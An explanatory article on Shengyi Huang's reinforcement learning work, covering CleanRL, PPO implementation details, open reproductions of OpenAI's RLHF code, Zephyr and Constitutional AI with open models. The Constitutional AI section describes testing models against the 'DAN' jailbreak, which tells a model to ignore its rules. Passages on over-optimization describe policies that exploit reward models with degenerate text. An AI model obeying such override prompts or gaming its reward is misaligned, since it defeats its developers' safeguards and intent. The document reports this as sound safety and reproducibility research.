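# Shengyi (Costa) Huang and the open reproduction of RLHF

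## 2020 to early 2024: game-playing agents, CleanRL and the details of PPO

Shengyi (Costa) Huang is a reinforcement learning researcher who publishes code under the name vwxyzjn. On GitHub he has listed a doctorate in computer science from Drexel University in Philadelphia and work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. His Hugging Face profile later added the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. He created CleanRL, a library of reinforcement learning programs short enough to read from top to bottom, and led two public reconstructions of the systems OpenAI first used to train language models on human preferences.

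Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. The published equations leave much of this process unspecified. In *Implementation Matters in Deep RL*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compared Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the most widely used algorithm in Huang's work, with an older method called TRPO. They traced most of PPO's higher reward to "code-level optimizations", choices that appear only in the code or that papers treat as minor details. A researcher who implements only the equations can end up with a much weaker agent without seeing an error message.

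### Policies, advantages and PPO

A policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ are the weights of the neural network that computes this probability. In a game, the state is the position and the action is a move. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word.

Policy gradient methods run the policy, then raise the log-probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed. Raw reward is a noisy measure of how good an action was, since a sensible move in a lost position still ends in a loss. Most algorithms therefore train a second network, the value model, to predict the total reward still to come, and replace the raw reward with the advantage $\hat{A}_t$, which is how much better the action at step $t$ turned out than the value model predicted.

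Fresh experience is expensive, so PPO takes several update steps on each batch and limits how far they can move the policy. It maximizes

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min\big(\hat{A}_t\,r_t,\ \hat{A}_t\,\bar{r}_t\big)\big], \qquad r_t = \frac{p_t(\theta)}{p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})}, \qquad \bar{r}_t = \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon).$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the batch, and $p_t(\theta)$ is the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to the action taken at step $t$. The policy that collected the batch had the weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$, so $r_t$ is the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. The clipped ratio $\bar{r}_t$ is $r_t$ limited to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.1 or 0.2. If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action has a positive advantage, the clipped term stops growing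 once the updates have made the action 20% more likely. The minimum is then the clipped term, so the gradient for that action is zero. The same happens for an action with a negative advantage once it has become 20% less likely. If an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum is the unclipped term, so later updates can still correct it.

### RLHF and DPO

RLHF brings this machinery to text, where no game engine keeps score. It usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers. Next, people compare answers to the same prompt, and a reward model $r_\phi$ learns to predict their choices. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the usual loss is

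$$-\log \sigma\left(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. In the last stage PPO trains the policy on the reward

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift toward text that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, a failure known as over-optimization.

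Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on stored preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. DPO is offline because its dataset stays fixed, whereas PPO is online and learns from text the current policy has just written.

### Illegal moves and an affordable strategy game

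Huang did his doctoral research on games at Drexel, where he worked with Santiago Ontañón, who created μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which players harvest resources, construct buildings and fight. The two released a wrapper that connected the game to Gym, OpenAI's common interface for training agents, with their paper *Comparing Observation and Action Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning in μRTS* (2019).

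Most possible moves in such a game are illegal. On a map of 24 by 24 cells with two usable units, an agent that picks a cell at random has a 2 in 576 chance of finding a unit. DeepMind's StarCraft II agent AlphaStar and OpenAI's Dota 2 agents had handled this by masking illegal actions. Before sampling, the program replaces the score of every illegal action with a huge negative number, which reduces its probability to practically zero. The agents' developers had described masking in a few sentences. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) studied how it affects learning.

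Their example has four actions with equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.25, and the reward is 1. If the agent samples the first action, the gradient on the four scores is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), which raises the first score and lowers the rest. If the third action is illegal, masking gives the other three a probability of about 0.33 each, and the gradient becomes (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), with zero for the illegal action's score. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The standard policy gradient theorem therefore applies, and the update is a true gradient for the masked policy, which is the policy that chooses the agent's actions.

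To test whether masking helps in practice, Huang and Ontañón trained PPO agents to harvest resources on four map sizes, with four random seeds for each setting. They compared masking with the common alternative of penalizing the agent for illegal moves, using penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. They also tried a "naive" variant that samples from the masked probabilities but computes the update from the unmasked ones, and tested agents trained with masks after removing the masks. The table gives the average reward per episode at the end of training, with only the best of the four settings shown for penalties.

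| Strategy | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Fines, best setting | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Naive masking | 59.61 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 38.50 |
| Mask removed after training | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |

Penalties for invalid actions worked only on the smallest map. The heaviest penalty did worst, apparently because it discouraged the agent from exploring. Naive masking scored well, and on the smallest map its agents even crossed to the far side for extra resources. But its policy changed much more from one update to the next, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, against 18% for proper masking. The gap between masking and penalties is too large to attribute to chance, but the experiment covered one simple task and the mask applied to only two of the eight parts of an action, so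 the results are weak evidence about other games.

The next step was the full game. AlphaStar had used 3,072 TPU cores and 50,400 CPU cores for 44 days, which put such research out of reach for nearly every university. In *Gym-μRTS* (2021), Huang, Ontañón and colleagues trained their best agent in 63 hours on a machine with one GPU, three virtual CPUs and 16 GB of memory.

The agent sees each map cell as 27 yes-or-no features, such as who owns the unit there and what it is doing. It has no pathfinding or other built-in help, so it must direct every worker one cell at a time. Each order consists of several choices (which unit, what type of action, which direction, what target), which together allow many millions of combinations. The network scores the options for each choice separately, which needs only a few hundred outputs, and a mask removes the illegal options. Masking the action type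 alone made little difference, but masking the parameters as well improved play considerably.

The best agent won 91% of its games against a pool of 13 bots, most of them past entrants in μRTS competitions, and won more often than it lost against each. Four of the 13 had also served as training opponents, and all games took place on a single, fully visible 16×16 map. Because wins are rare early in training, the agent was also rewarded for useful steps, with 1 point per resource harvested and 4 per combat unit produced, compared with 10 for a win. Huang and colleagues reported that agents trained with different random seeds earned nearly the same number of points but differed drastically in how often they won. The agents had learned to collect points better than they had learned to win. RLHF creates the same kind of gap between a reward model's score and what people want.

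### CleanRL

The Gym-μRTS agents started from a PPO program that copied OpenAI's code detail by detail, and writing such programs became a project in itself. *CleanRL* (Huang, Dossa and colleagues, 2021) describes a library that puts each algorithm, together with everything specific to one family of tasks, in a single file. Its PPO took 321 lines for simple control problems, 337 for Atari games and 331 for simulated robots. In other libraries, by Huang and colleagues' count, a reader had to follow the same algorithm through 7 to 15 files and sometimes thousands of lines.

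The three PPO files deliberately share most of their code, so a reader can compare two of them and see everything that Atari games require in about 30 changed lines. If a new version scores higher, the same comparison shows every change that could be responsible. Most variables are at the top level of the program, so a researcher can halt a run and inspect them directly. Invalid action masking took about 40 lines to add, compared with 600 or more in a modular library, where the programmer must also make existing classes more general.

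CleanRL can also record runs with Weights & Biases, a commercial tracking service. Each record includes the source code, software versions, settings, exact command, learning curves and videos of play, so readers can trace a curve to the run that produced it. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names CleanRL among the projects whose clear and accessible logs set a standard its authors intend to follow.

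CleanRL's developers warn in its documentation that it is not a modular library, so its algorithms are not designed to be imported into other programs as components. A programmer who finds a mistake in code repeated in ten files has to correct all ten. The developers acknowledge this drawback and recommend CleanRL to people who want to understand every detail of an algorithm or to prototype features that modular libraries do not support. A modular library remains the better choice for application builders who want a stable interface and tested parts. Huang, Dossa and colleagues published the final description, *CleanRL* (2022), in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, by which time the author list had grown from four to seven.

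### The 37 details

PPO had proved hard to reproduce even though OpenAI had released its code in a repository called Baselines. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Huang, Dossa and colleagues, March 2022), a post on the Blog Track of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, explains why. It begins with the history of the repository, whose maintainers had rewritten the code several times, with different scores as a result. On the Atari game Breakout, the original PPO paper reported 274.8 points, and a 2018 version of the code scored 114.3. The last version, from January 2020, scored about 409 when Huang's group ran it. The group took that version as the official one and listed its implementation details.

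Thirteen of the details apply to every task. Nine concern Atari games, nine concern robots and other tasks with continuous actions, five concern networks with a memory (LSTMs), and one concerns actions made up of several simultaneous choices. Some have obvious purposes, while others look like accidents. One Atari detail is to press the fire button to start games that would otherwise stand still. Anecdotally, nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knows where it came from.

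The first core detail is how PPO gathers experience. The program runs $N$ copies of the game side by side, advances each by $M$ steps, and learns from those $N \times M$ steps. The Atari settings use 8 copies and 128 steps, so a batch holds 1,024 steps. Collection stops after $M$ steps whether or not a game has ended, and the value model estimates the reward that would have followed. The next round continues each game from where it stopped. Many programmers instead wait for complete games, which fills the memory when a game can last 100,000 steps.

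Another detail is that PPO whitens the advantages, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The Baselines code does this within each mini-batch (for Atari, a random quarter of the batch, used for one update) rather than over the whole batch, so the same move can carry a slightly different weight depending on which others are in its mini-batch. A large earlier study by Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that whitening within mini-batches hardly affects performance, but a program that skips it will not produce matching numbers.

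The third example is the clipping of the value model's loss:

$$L^{V} = \max\left[(V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{targ}})^2,\ \left(\operatorname{clip}(V_{\text{new}},\,V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\,V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon) - V_{\text{targ}}\right)^2\right].$$

$V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction made when the batch was collected, $V_{\text{new}}$ the current one, and $V_{\text{targ}}$ the target. Once a prediction has moved more than $\epsilon$ toward a distant target, the clipped term is the larger of the two and no longer changes, so learning on that example stops. Engstrom and colleagues had found no evidence that this clipping helps, and Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that it can hurt. Huang's group kept it because they wanted to reproduce PPO rather than improve it. For the same reason, they kept the Baselines code's treatment of a game that hits its time limit as if it had ended, which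 they regarded as a flaw.

To check the result, they ran their programs and OpenAI's on three environments for each category after the core one, with three random seeds per environment, and compared the learning curves. The scores matched closely, as did internal quantities such as the policy and value losses. The match in internal quantities is stronger evidence, since two programs can reach similar scores while working differently. Three seeds would still miss a small discrepancy. The group also didn't test the effect of removing any details, so the list describes what PPO's code does without ranking the details by importance.

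Huang and his co-authors also shared their debugging methods. One is to fix all random seeds and look for the first number that differs from the reference program's. Another is to check that the ratio $r_t$ equals exactly 1 in the first update on each batch, when the old and new policies are still identical. Any other value means the program has failed to reconstruct the probabilities under which it acted. As a rule of thumb, they judged an unfamiliar PPO program by whether it scored 400 on Breakout.

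The post also drew a response from outside reinforcement learning. In *Details of implementation of machine learning algorithms* (2022), on a Columbia University statistics blog, Ben Bales compared its subject to the accumulated tricks of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of statistical sampling methods. Bales disclosed that he worked at the same company as Huang. One reader, in notes also titled *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, observes that PPO libraries often refer to the post, but complains that many entries merely state what the code does and give no useful tip. The complaint is fair if one wants advice on tuning, but reproducing a result requires a plain statement of what the code does. Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) later drew up the same kind of list for OpenAI's first RLHF code in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

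### A2C as a special case of PPO

Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) also used this close reading of code to show, in *A2C is a special case of PPO*, that PPO becomes Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) under certain settings. A2C is an older algorithm that makes one ordinary policy gradient update per batch, and textbooks and libraries had treated it and PPO as separate methods.

Suppose PPO makes a single update on the whole batch. At that moment the new policy is still the old one, so $r_t = 1$ for every action. A ratio of 1 lies inside the clipping range, both terms in the minimum are equal, and the objective reduces to the average of $r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t$. The ratio's value is 1, but its gradient is not zero. With $p_t(\theta)$ again as the probability of the action taken at step $t$,

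$$\nabla_\theta r_t(\theta) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_t(\theta)}{p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})} = r_t(\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t(\theta) = \nabla_\theta \log p_t(\theta).$$

Multiplying this by the advantage and averaging gives A2C's gradient. If PPO split the batch into mini-batches, the argument would hold only for the first one, because that update would change the policy.

For the two programs to agree, their remaining settings must also match, so Huang and colleagues gave PPO A2C's optimizer (RMSprop, with the same constants), a fixed learning rate of 0.0007 and 5 steps of experience per update. They set the parameter $\lambda$ of PPO's advantage estimator to 1, which reduces the estimate to the return minus the predicted value, and turned off advantage normalization and value clipping. They then trained the Stable-Baselines3 versions of both algorithms for 3,000 steps on CartPole, a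 toy pole-balancing problem, with the same random seed. The two trained networks matched, and the weights in each layer had identical sums to the four decimal places printed.

The claim rests on the derivation, so one short run on a toy problem is enough to confirm that the list of settings is complete. Papers that report PPO beating A2C have in effect compared two configurations of one algorithm. These configurations are not necessarily equally good, since PPO's usual settings, unlike A2C's, reuse data by making several passes over each batch.

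### Faster training and public records

Huang is the third author of EnvPool, a program led by Weng that speeds up training by running many game copies in parallel in C++. It made the Atari version of PPO from the 37 details post about three times faster, with no loss in learning per step. Asynchronous systems gain speed by letting some processes play while others train. The players then use outdated copies of the policy, and how outdated depends on the relative speed of the machines, so identical settings can give different learning curves on different hardware. *Cleanba*, by Huang, Weng and colleagues, presented a distributed platform meant to avoid this problem, with PPO and the asynchronous algorithm IMPALA in single files of about 700 lines each. They tested it on 57 Atari games and reported reproducible results across hardware settings. The records of many such experiments went into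 Open RL Benchmark, a public collection that also shows running times, processor use and videos of the agents. It held over 1,000 experiments at an early count and thousands by the 2021 CleanRL paper, covering at least 7 algorithms and 40 games. A paper about the collection, *Open RL Benchmark*, followed in February 2024.

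## 2023 to early 2024: matching OpenAI's first RLHF code

In October 2023 Huang, by then at Hugging Face, published *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* with Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra. They used the same method as the 37 details post, but for language models instead of games. They ran an old OpenAI program, lm-human-preferences, then rebuilt it and wrote down everything the rebuilding required. OpenAI had released the program with its first paper on RLHF for language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019).

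Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue short excerpts from novels in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Labelers picked the best of four continuations. After about 5,000 such choices per style, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Two further tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and news articles, used up to 60,000 choices. The public code works only with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and stored labels.

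### Matching the learning curves

As with the 37 details, Huang and his co-authors compared whole learning curves, not only final scores, because two RLHF programs can reach the same reward while moving very different distances from the original model. The project's repository, vwxyzjn's *lm-human-preference-details*, plots the score, the KL, the KL coefficient, the policy and value losses, the fraction of clipped updates and other quantities, with ten random seeds for each style. If a curve departs from OpenAI's, knowing which metric diverged and at which training step narrows the search for the cause. The two sets of curves were nearly identical in the end.

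To get the original curves, the group first had to run a program written in TensorFlow 1, an obsolete framework, on eight V100 GPUs with 32 GB of memory each. A single GPU ran out of memory, as did eight 16 GB cards, and the newer A100 cards were incompatible with the old software. Only Amazon's cloud service rented a suitable machine. Part of OpenAI's training text had been lost or corrupted, so Huang and colleagues substituted similar public datasets and warned that this might affect performance.

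The matching curves are good evidence that the new PyTorch and JAX code behaves as OpenAI's did on the small model and the stored labels. Huang's group did not repeat the human evaluations, so the 88% and 86% figures come only from OpenAI.

### From prompt to score

The program processes many prompts at once, so they must all have the same length. In the style tasks, it allows 64 tokens for the prompt and 24 for the response. It cuts longer prompts and fills shorter ones with a padding token. Many programmers reuse the EOS token as padding, but OpenAI's code uses a separate token ID outside GPT-2's vocabulary, and Huang's group also kept the padding and EOS tokens distinct.

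Padding also shifts the position index, the number that encodes a token's place in the text. Suppose a prompt has one real token and two padding tokens, and a three-token response follows. Counting every token from 0 would put the response at positions 3, 4 and 5. OpenAI's code skips the padding, so the six tokens get positions 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The response is then at positions 1, 2 and 3, as it would be without padding, and a mask hides the padding tokens from the rest of the network. To get the same outputs from Hugging Face's software, the group padded on the left and supplied the positions explicitly. They had to leave the positions out when generating text, because the software already corrects them then and a second correction ruined the output.

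The next detail concerns the sampling temperature $T$. GPT-2 computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each possible next token, and the program turns these into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely. If only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 1, the more likely one has a probability of 0.73 at $T=1$ and 0.81 at $T=0.7$, the value used for the style tasks. OpenAI's code divides the logits by $T$ when it samples and again when it computes the log-probabilities for training. Without the second division, the probabilities used in training differ from those used to sample the text. The "naive" masking in Huang's strategy-game experiments caused the same kind of mismatch. In an informal test without this division, the KL rose faster than expected and performance was worse.

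A reward model's raw scores have no natural scale, since its loss depends only on differences between scores. OpenAI's code fixes the scale by collecting responses from the original language model, measuring the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores, and replacing every score $r$ with

$$g\,r + b, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If the raw scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 4, then $g = 0.25$ and $b = -0.5$, and a raw score of 6 becomes 1. The code normalizes scores this way both before and after training the reward model, so a score of 0 is always typical of the original model.

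Ziegler and colleagues wanted labelers to compare complete sentences, so they showed them only continuations with a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, cut off there. During PPO training, the policy always writes 24 tokens, even if it produces an EOS token earlier. The program finds the first full stop from token 16 onward, replaces everything after it with padding, and scores the result with the reward model. If there is no such full stop, it discards the reward model's score and assigns −1, which is one standard deviation below the original model's average. Trained policies often score between 2 and 5, so a missing full stop lowers their score by several points. Ziegler and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation to the end of a sentence and chose it because it was easy to build in.

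### The KL penalty, token by token

The reward model scores only the finished response, but the program applies the KL penalty at every token. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the text "usually, he would", where "usually" is the prompt and the comma, "he" and "would" are the three tokens of the response.

| | comma | he | would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −3.3213 | −4.9980 | −3.8690 |
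| Log-probability, current policy | −3.6528 | −5.0406 | −3.2339 |
| Difference | −0.3315 | −0.0426 | 0.6351 |
| Penalty term, −0.15 × difference | 0.0497 | 0.0064 | −0.0953 |
| Score from the reward model | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Reward used for training | 0.0497 | 0.0064 | 0.3047 |

The update has nearly doubled the probability of "would", from 2.1% to 3.9%, which lowers that token's reward. The other two tokens have become less likely than under the reference model, which raises their rewards slightly. The three rewards add up to 0.361, which is the score of 0.4 minus 0.15 times 0.261, the sum of the differences. Individual differences can be negative, but their sum, averaged over many texts sampled from the current policy, estimates the KL divergence, which is never negative.

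The example printed in the post omits the minus sign and adds the differences to the reward. Anyone who copied it literally would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. The training logs follow the correct rule: one sample from OpenAI's code has a score of 1.86, a KL of 7.88 and a total of 0.68, which is 1.86 − 0.15 × 7.88. A sign bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code once reversed both the reward and the KL penalty, so their model wrote fluent text but was optimized for the lowest possible ratings. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only that. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

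The coefficient $\beta$ need not stay at 0.15. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks they let the program adjust $\beta$ after each batch:

$$e = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + e\,\frac{n}{10{,}000}\right),$$

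where $n$ is the number of samples in the batch. With a target of 6, a measured KL of 12 gives an error of 1, which the clipping reduces to 0.2. For the paper's batches of 1,024 samples, $\beta$ then rises by about 2%, from 0.15 to 0.153. These small steps add up. In one sample from the descriptiveness run of the reproduction, a score of 4.89 and a KL of 10.19 yield a total of 1.09, so $\beta$ had by then reached about 0.37.

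Huang's post describes the KL in this rule as the distance between the current and previous policies. In Ziegler and colleagues' formula, it is the distance between the current policy and the original language model, and only controlling that distance keeps total drift near a target. Adaptive control has since become less common. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most modern programs keep the coefficient fixed.

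### The Adam discrepancy

Even with all these details in place, a program can differ from the original because two frameworks use the same name for slightly different calculations. The variance used in whitening is a small example. For nine rewards evenly spaced from 1.2 to 2.0, TensorFlow's variance function returns 0.0667 and PyTorch's returns 0.0750, because PyTorch by default divides by one less than the number of values. The difference that mattered most was in Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into changes in the weights.

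For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of the gradient and a running average $v_t$ of its square. It moves the weight by roughly the learning rate $\alpha$ times $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, so weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, which Adam corrects with the factors $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ (these betas are decay rates and have nothing to do with the KL coefficient). A small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The paper that introduced Adam contains two versions of the formula, which differ in where $\varepsilon$ enters. PyTorch uses one and TensorFlow the other. Written in the same form, they are

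$$\text{PyTorch:}\quad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}},$$

$$\text{TensorFlow:}\quad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon}.$$

The last term is constant in TensorFlow, but in PyTorch it starts small and grows toward $\varepsilon$. With the usual $\beta_2 = 0.999$, it is about $\varepsilon/32$ at step 1, $\varepsilon/3$ at step 100 and $0.8\varepsilon$ at step 1,000. The smaller denominator makes PyTorch's weight updates larger early in training.

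How much further PyTorch moves a weight than TensorFlow does depends on the gradient $g$. At the first step, the formulas reduce to $\alpha g/(|g| + \varepsilon)$ for PyTorch and about $\alpha g/(|g| + 32\varepsilon)$ for TensorFlow. A weight moves almost equally far in both if its gradient is a thousand times larger than $\varepsilon$, but about 16 times further in PyTorch if its gradient equals $\varepsilon$. The discrepancy therefore matters most when $\varepsilon$ is large, and the post's example uses 0.00001, a thousand times the typical setting.

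To isolate the effect, Huang and colleagues saved the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's code and trained on the same data with each optimizer. They compared the policy before and after the first two epochs.

| | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
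| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the approximate KL was about six times larger and PPO clipped 4.4 times as many ratios. One token became 81% more likely, compared with at most 23% in the original. When the group wrote their own Adam with TensorFlow's formula, nearly all of the difference disappeared. Because the data were identical, this is strong evidence that the optimizer caused the difference.

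The effect on the finished model is less clear. With the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the two optimizers performed about equally well. With gpt2-xl, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, PyTorch's Adam produced large spikes in KL and score, especially on the sentiment task. In one run the KL reached 17.5 against a target of 6, which Huang and colleagues took as a sign of over-optimization. They also suspected a link between oversized first updates and negative measured KL, a common complaint about RLHF programs. In their explanation, which they did not test, an oversized first update makes the penalty so large that the policy may learn to exploit the penalty instead of the score.

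They also did not establish why the larger model suffered more. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) suggests a possible reason. Gradient size changes with network width, so a fixed $\varepsilon$ that is negligible in one model can matter in another. In the paper's experiments, an $\varepsilon$ that was too small caused instability, and one that was too large gave worse results. The paper proposes a one-line change to Adam that removes $\varepsilon$.

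### What they could not reproduce

Huang's group did not reproduce the summarization results. They ran OpenAI's code on TL;DR, the Reddit task, but it used only about 30% of the GPUs' capacity and took almost four days per run. At $31.212 an hour, each run cost nearly $3,000.

Training was also brittle. Ziegler and colleagues had described their summarizers as "smart copiers" because they copied whole sentences from the post while skipping greetings and other preamble. In the new run, the reward rose, but the policy did not learn to copy this way. Huang and colleagues printed several failures, including one in which the policy responded to a long post about a couple, a pregnancy and unsupportive relatives by repeating "We're dating now" over and over. This response earned a score of 2.09. Its KL was 19.45, but the coefficient for this task was only 0.03, so the penalty took off less than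 0.6. Huang and a larger group returned to TL;DR with OpenAI's later code and succeeded in March 2024.

### Zephyr

Some of Huang's colleagues were meanwhile avoiding PPO. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month as the RLHF post, describes a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with DPO and without any human labels. Huang is the seventh of 14 authors, and the paper does not list their individual roles.

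The team started from Mistral 7B, an open model, and fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They had filtered these from a set of 1.47 million, partly to remove a habit of prefacing answers with remarks such as "I don't have personal experiences". For the preference data they took 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models and ratings by GPT-4. The highest-rated answer became the preferred one $y_w$, and a random choice among the other three became the rejected one $y_l$. DPO then minimized

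$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\beta$ times the log-ratio in place of the score. Training took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs because the model didn't have to generate text.

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, ten times larger and trained with extensive human feedback, scored 6.86, and GPT-4 scored 8.99. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Zephyr won 90.6% of comparisons and Llama 2 Chat won 92.7%. Zephyr remained much weaker in mathematics and coding.

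Tunstall and colleagues also tested which training steps mattered, running each for one epoch. SFT alone scored 6.64, and SFT followed by DPO scored 7.00. A second round of SFT on the preferred answers lowered the score to 6.19, so the benefit of DPO came from comparing good answers with bad ones rather than imitating the good ones. DPO without SFT scored only 4.76, because the model failed to learn the format of a conversation.

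GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and graded the results, and the team acknowledged that GPT-4 tends to favor long answers and models trained on its own output. The comparison with Llama 2 Chat may therefore overstate Zephyr's performance. The paper also does not address safety. When asked for a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one and added a disclaimer.

### Constitutional AI with open models

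Huang took up the safety problem as first author of Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (February 2024). In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. The team wanted to find out whether a small open model could do this.

The team took about 42,600 prompts that Anthropic had collected to provoke harmful answers and gave them to Mistral 7B Instruct, a helpful model with few safeguards. The model answered each prompt, criticized its answer under one of Anthropic's principles, and rewrote it. Half of the conversations became SFT data for training the model to give the revised answer at once. The other half became preference pairs, with the revision preferred and the first answer rejected. The model sometimes missed obvious harm in its critiques and often began its revisions with phrases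 like "sure, here is a revised response", so the team added worked examples to the prompt. To produce so much text, they built llm-swarm, which spreads generation over many GPUs.

They then trained the base version of Mistral 7B on these data mixed with ordinary conversations and counted how often the models avoided undesirable content on ten harmful prompts held out from training. They repeated the test with a system prompt asking for safe behavior, and with a "DAN" prompt, a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to ignore its rules.

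| | No extra prompt | Safety prompt | DAN | Safety prompt + DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional data, SFT only | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Constitutional data, SFT and DPO | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Baseline, SFT and DPO | 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

The constitutional data helped far more than the safety prompt, which did not help the baseline. DPO added nothing measurable to SFT in this test. The constitutional data also did not reduce helpfulness. With 15% of it in the mix, the SFT model's MT-Bench score rose from about 6.25 to 6.38, probably because the revisions came from a stronger model. A second version, with principles rewritten to produce sarcastic refusals in the style of xAI's Grok, resisted the jailbreak in nine of ten cases after DPO, but the team found it too snarky and recommended the SFT model.

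The table is weak evidence about other kinds of attack because it covers only ten prompts, all from the same collection as the training data. The method's success may also depend on the model that writes the critiques. Menke and Tan, in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tried self-critique on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whose safeguards had been removed. It significantly reduced harm in the Llama-based models, but the others had trouble recognizing harmful answers.

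## March 2024: reproducing OpenAI's summarization results

Huang returned to the TL;DR task in March 2024 with *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, written with five co-authors from Hugging Face, the Mila institute in Montreal and the games company NetEase. They set out to reproduce OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*. That 2020 paper, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, followed up on Ziegler and colleagues' paper and reported better results from larger models. Huang led the project. Michael Noukhovitch helped check the early design choices, Arian Hosseini led the analysis of summary length, and Weixun Wang compared the reward models' choices with GPT-3.5's.

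### Why Reddit summaries

Open-source developers had struggled to reproduce the pipeline behind OpenAI's instruction-following models. Huang and colleagues blamed subtle implementation details, slow training and the difficulty of judging the output. Grading 800 lines of generated code is hard, for example, but a summary of a Reddit post is only a sentence or two long, and a bad one usually gets facts wrong, misses the main point or invents something. Short texts also make training faster, so the group could correct and rerun the whole pipeline many times.

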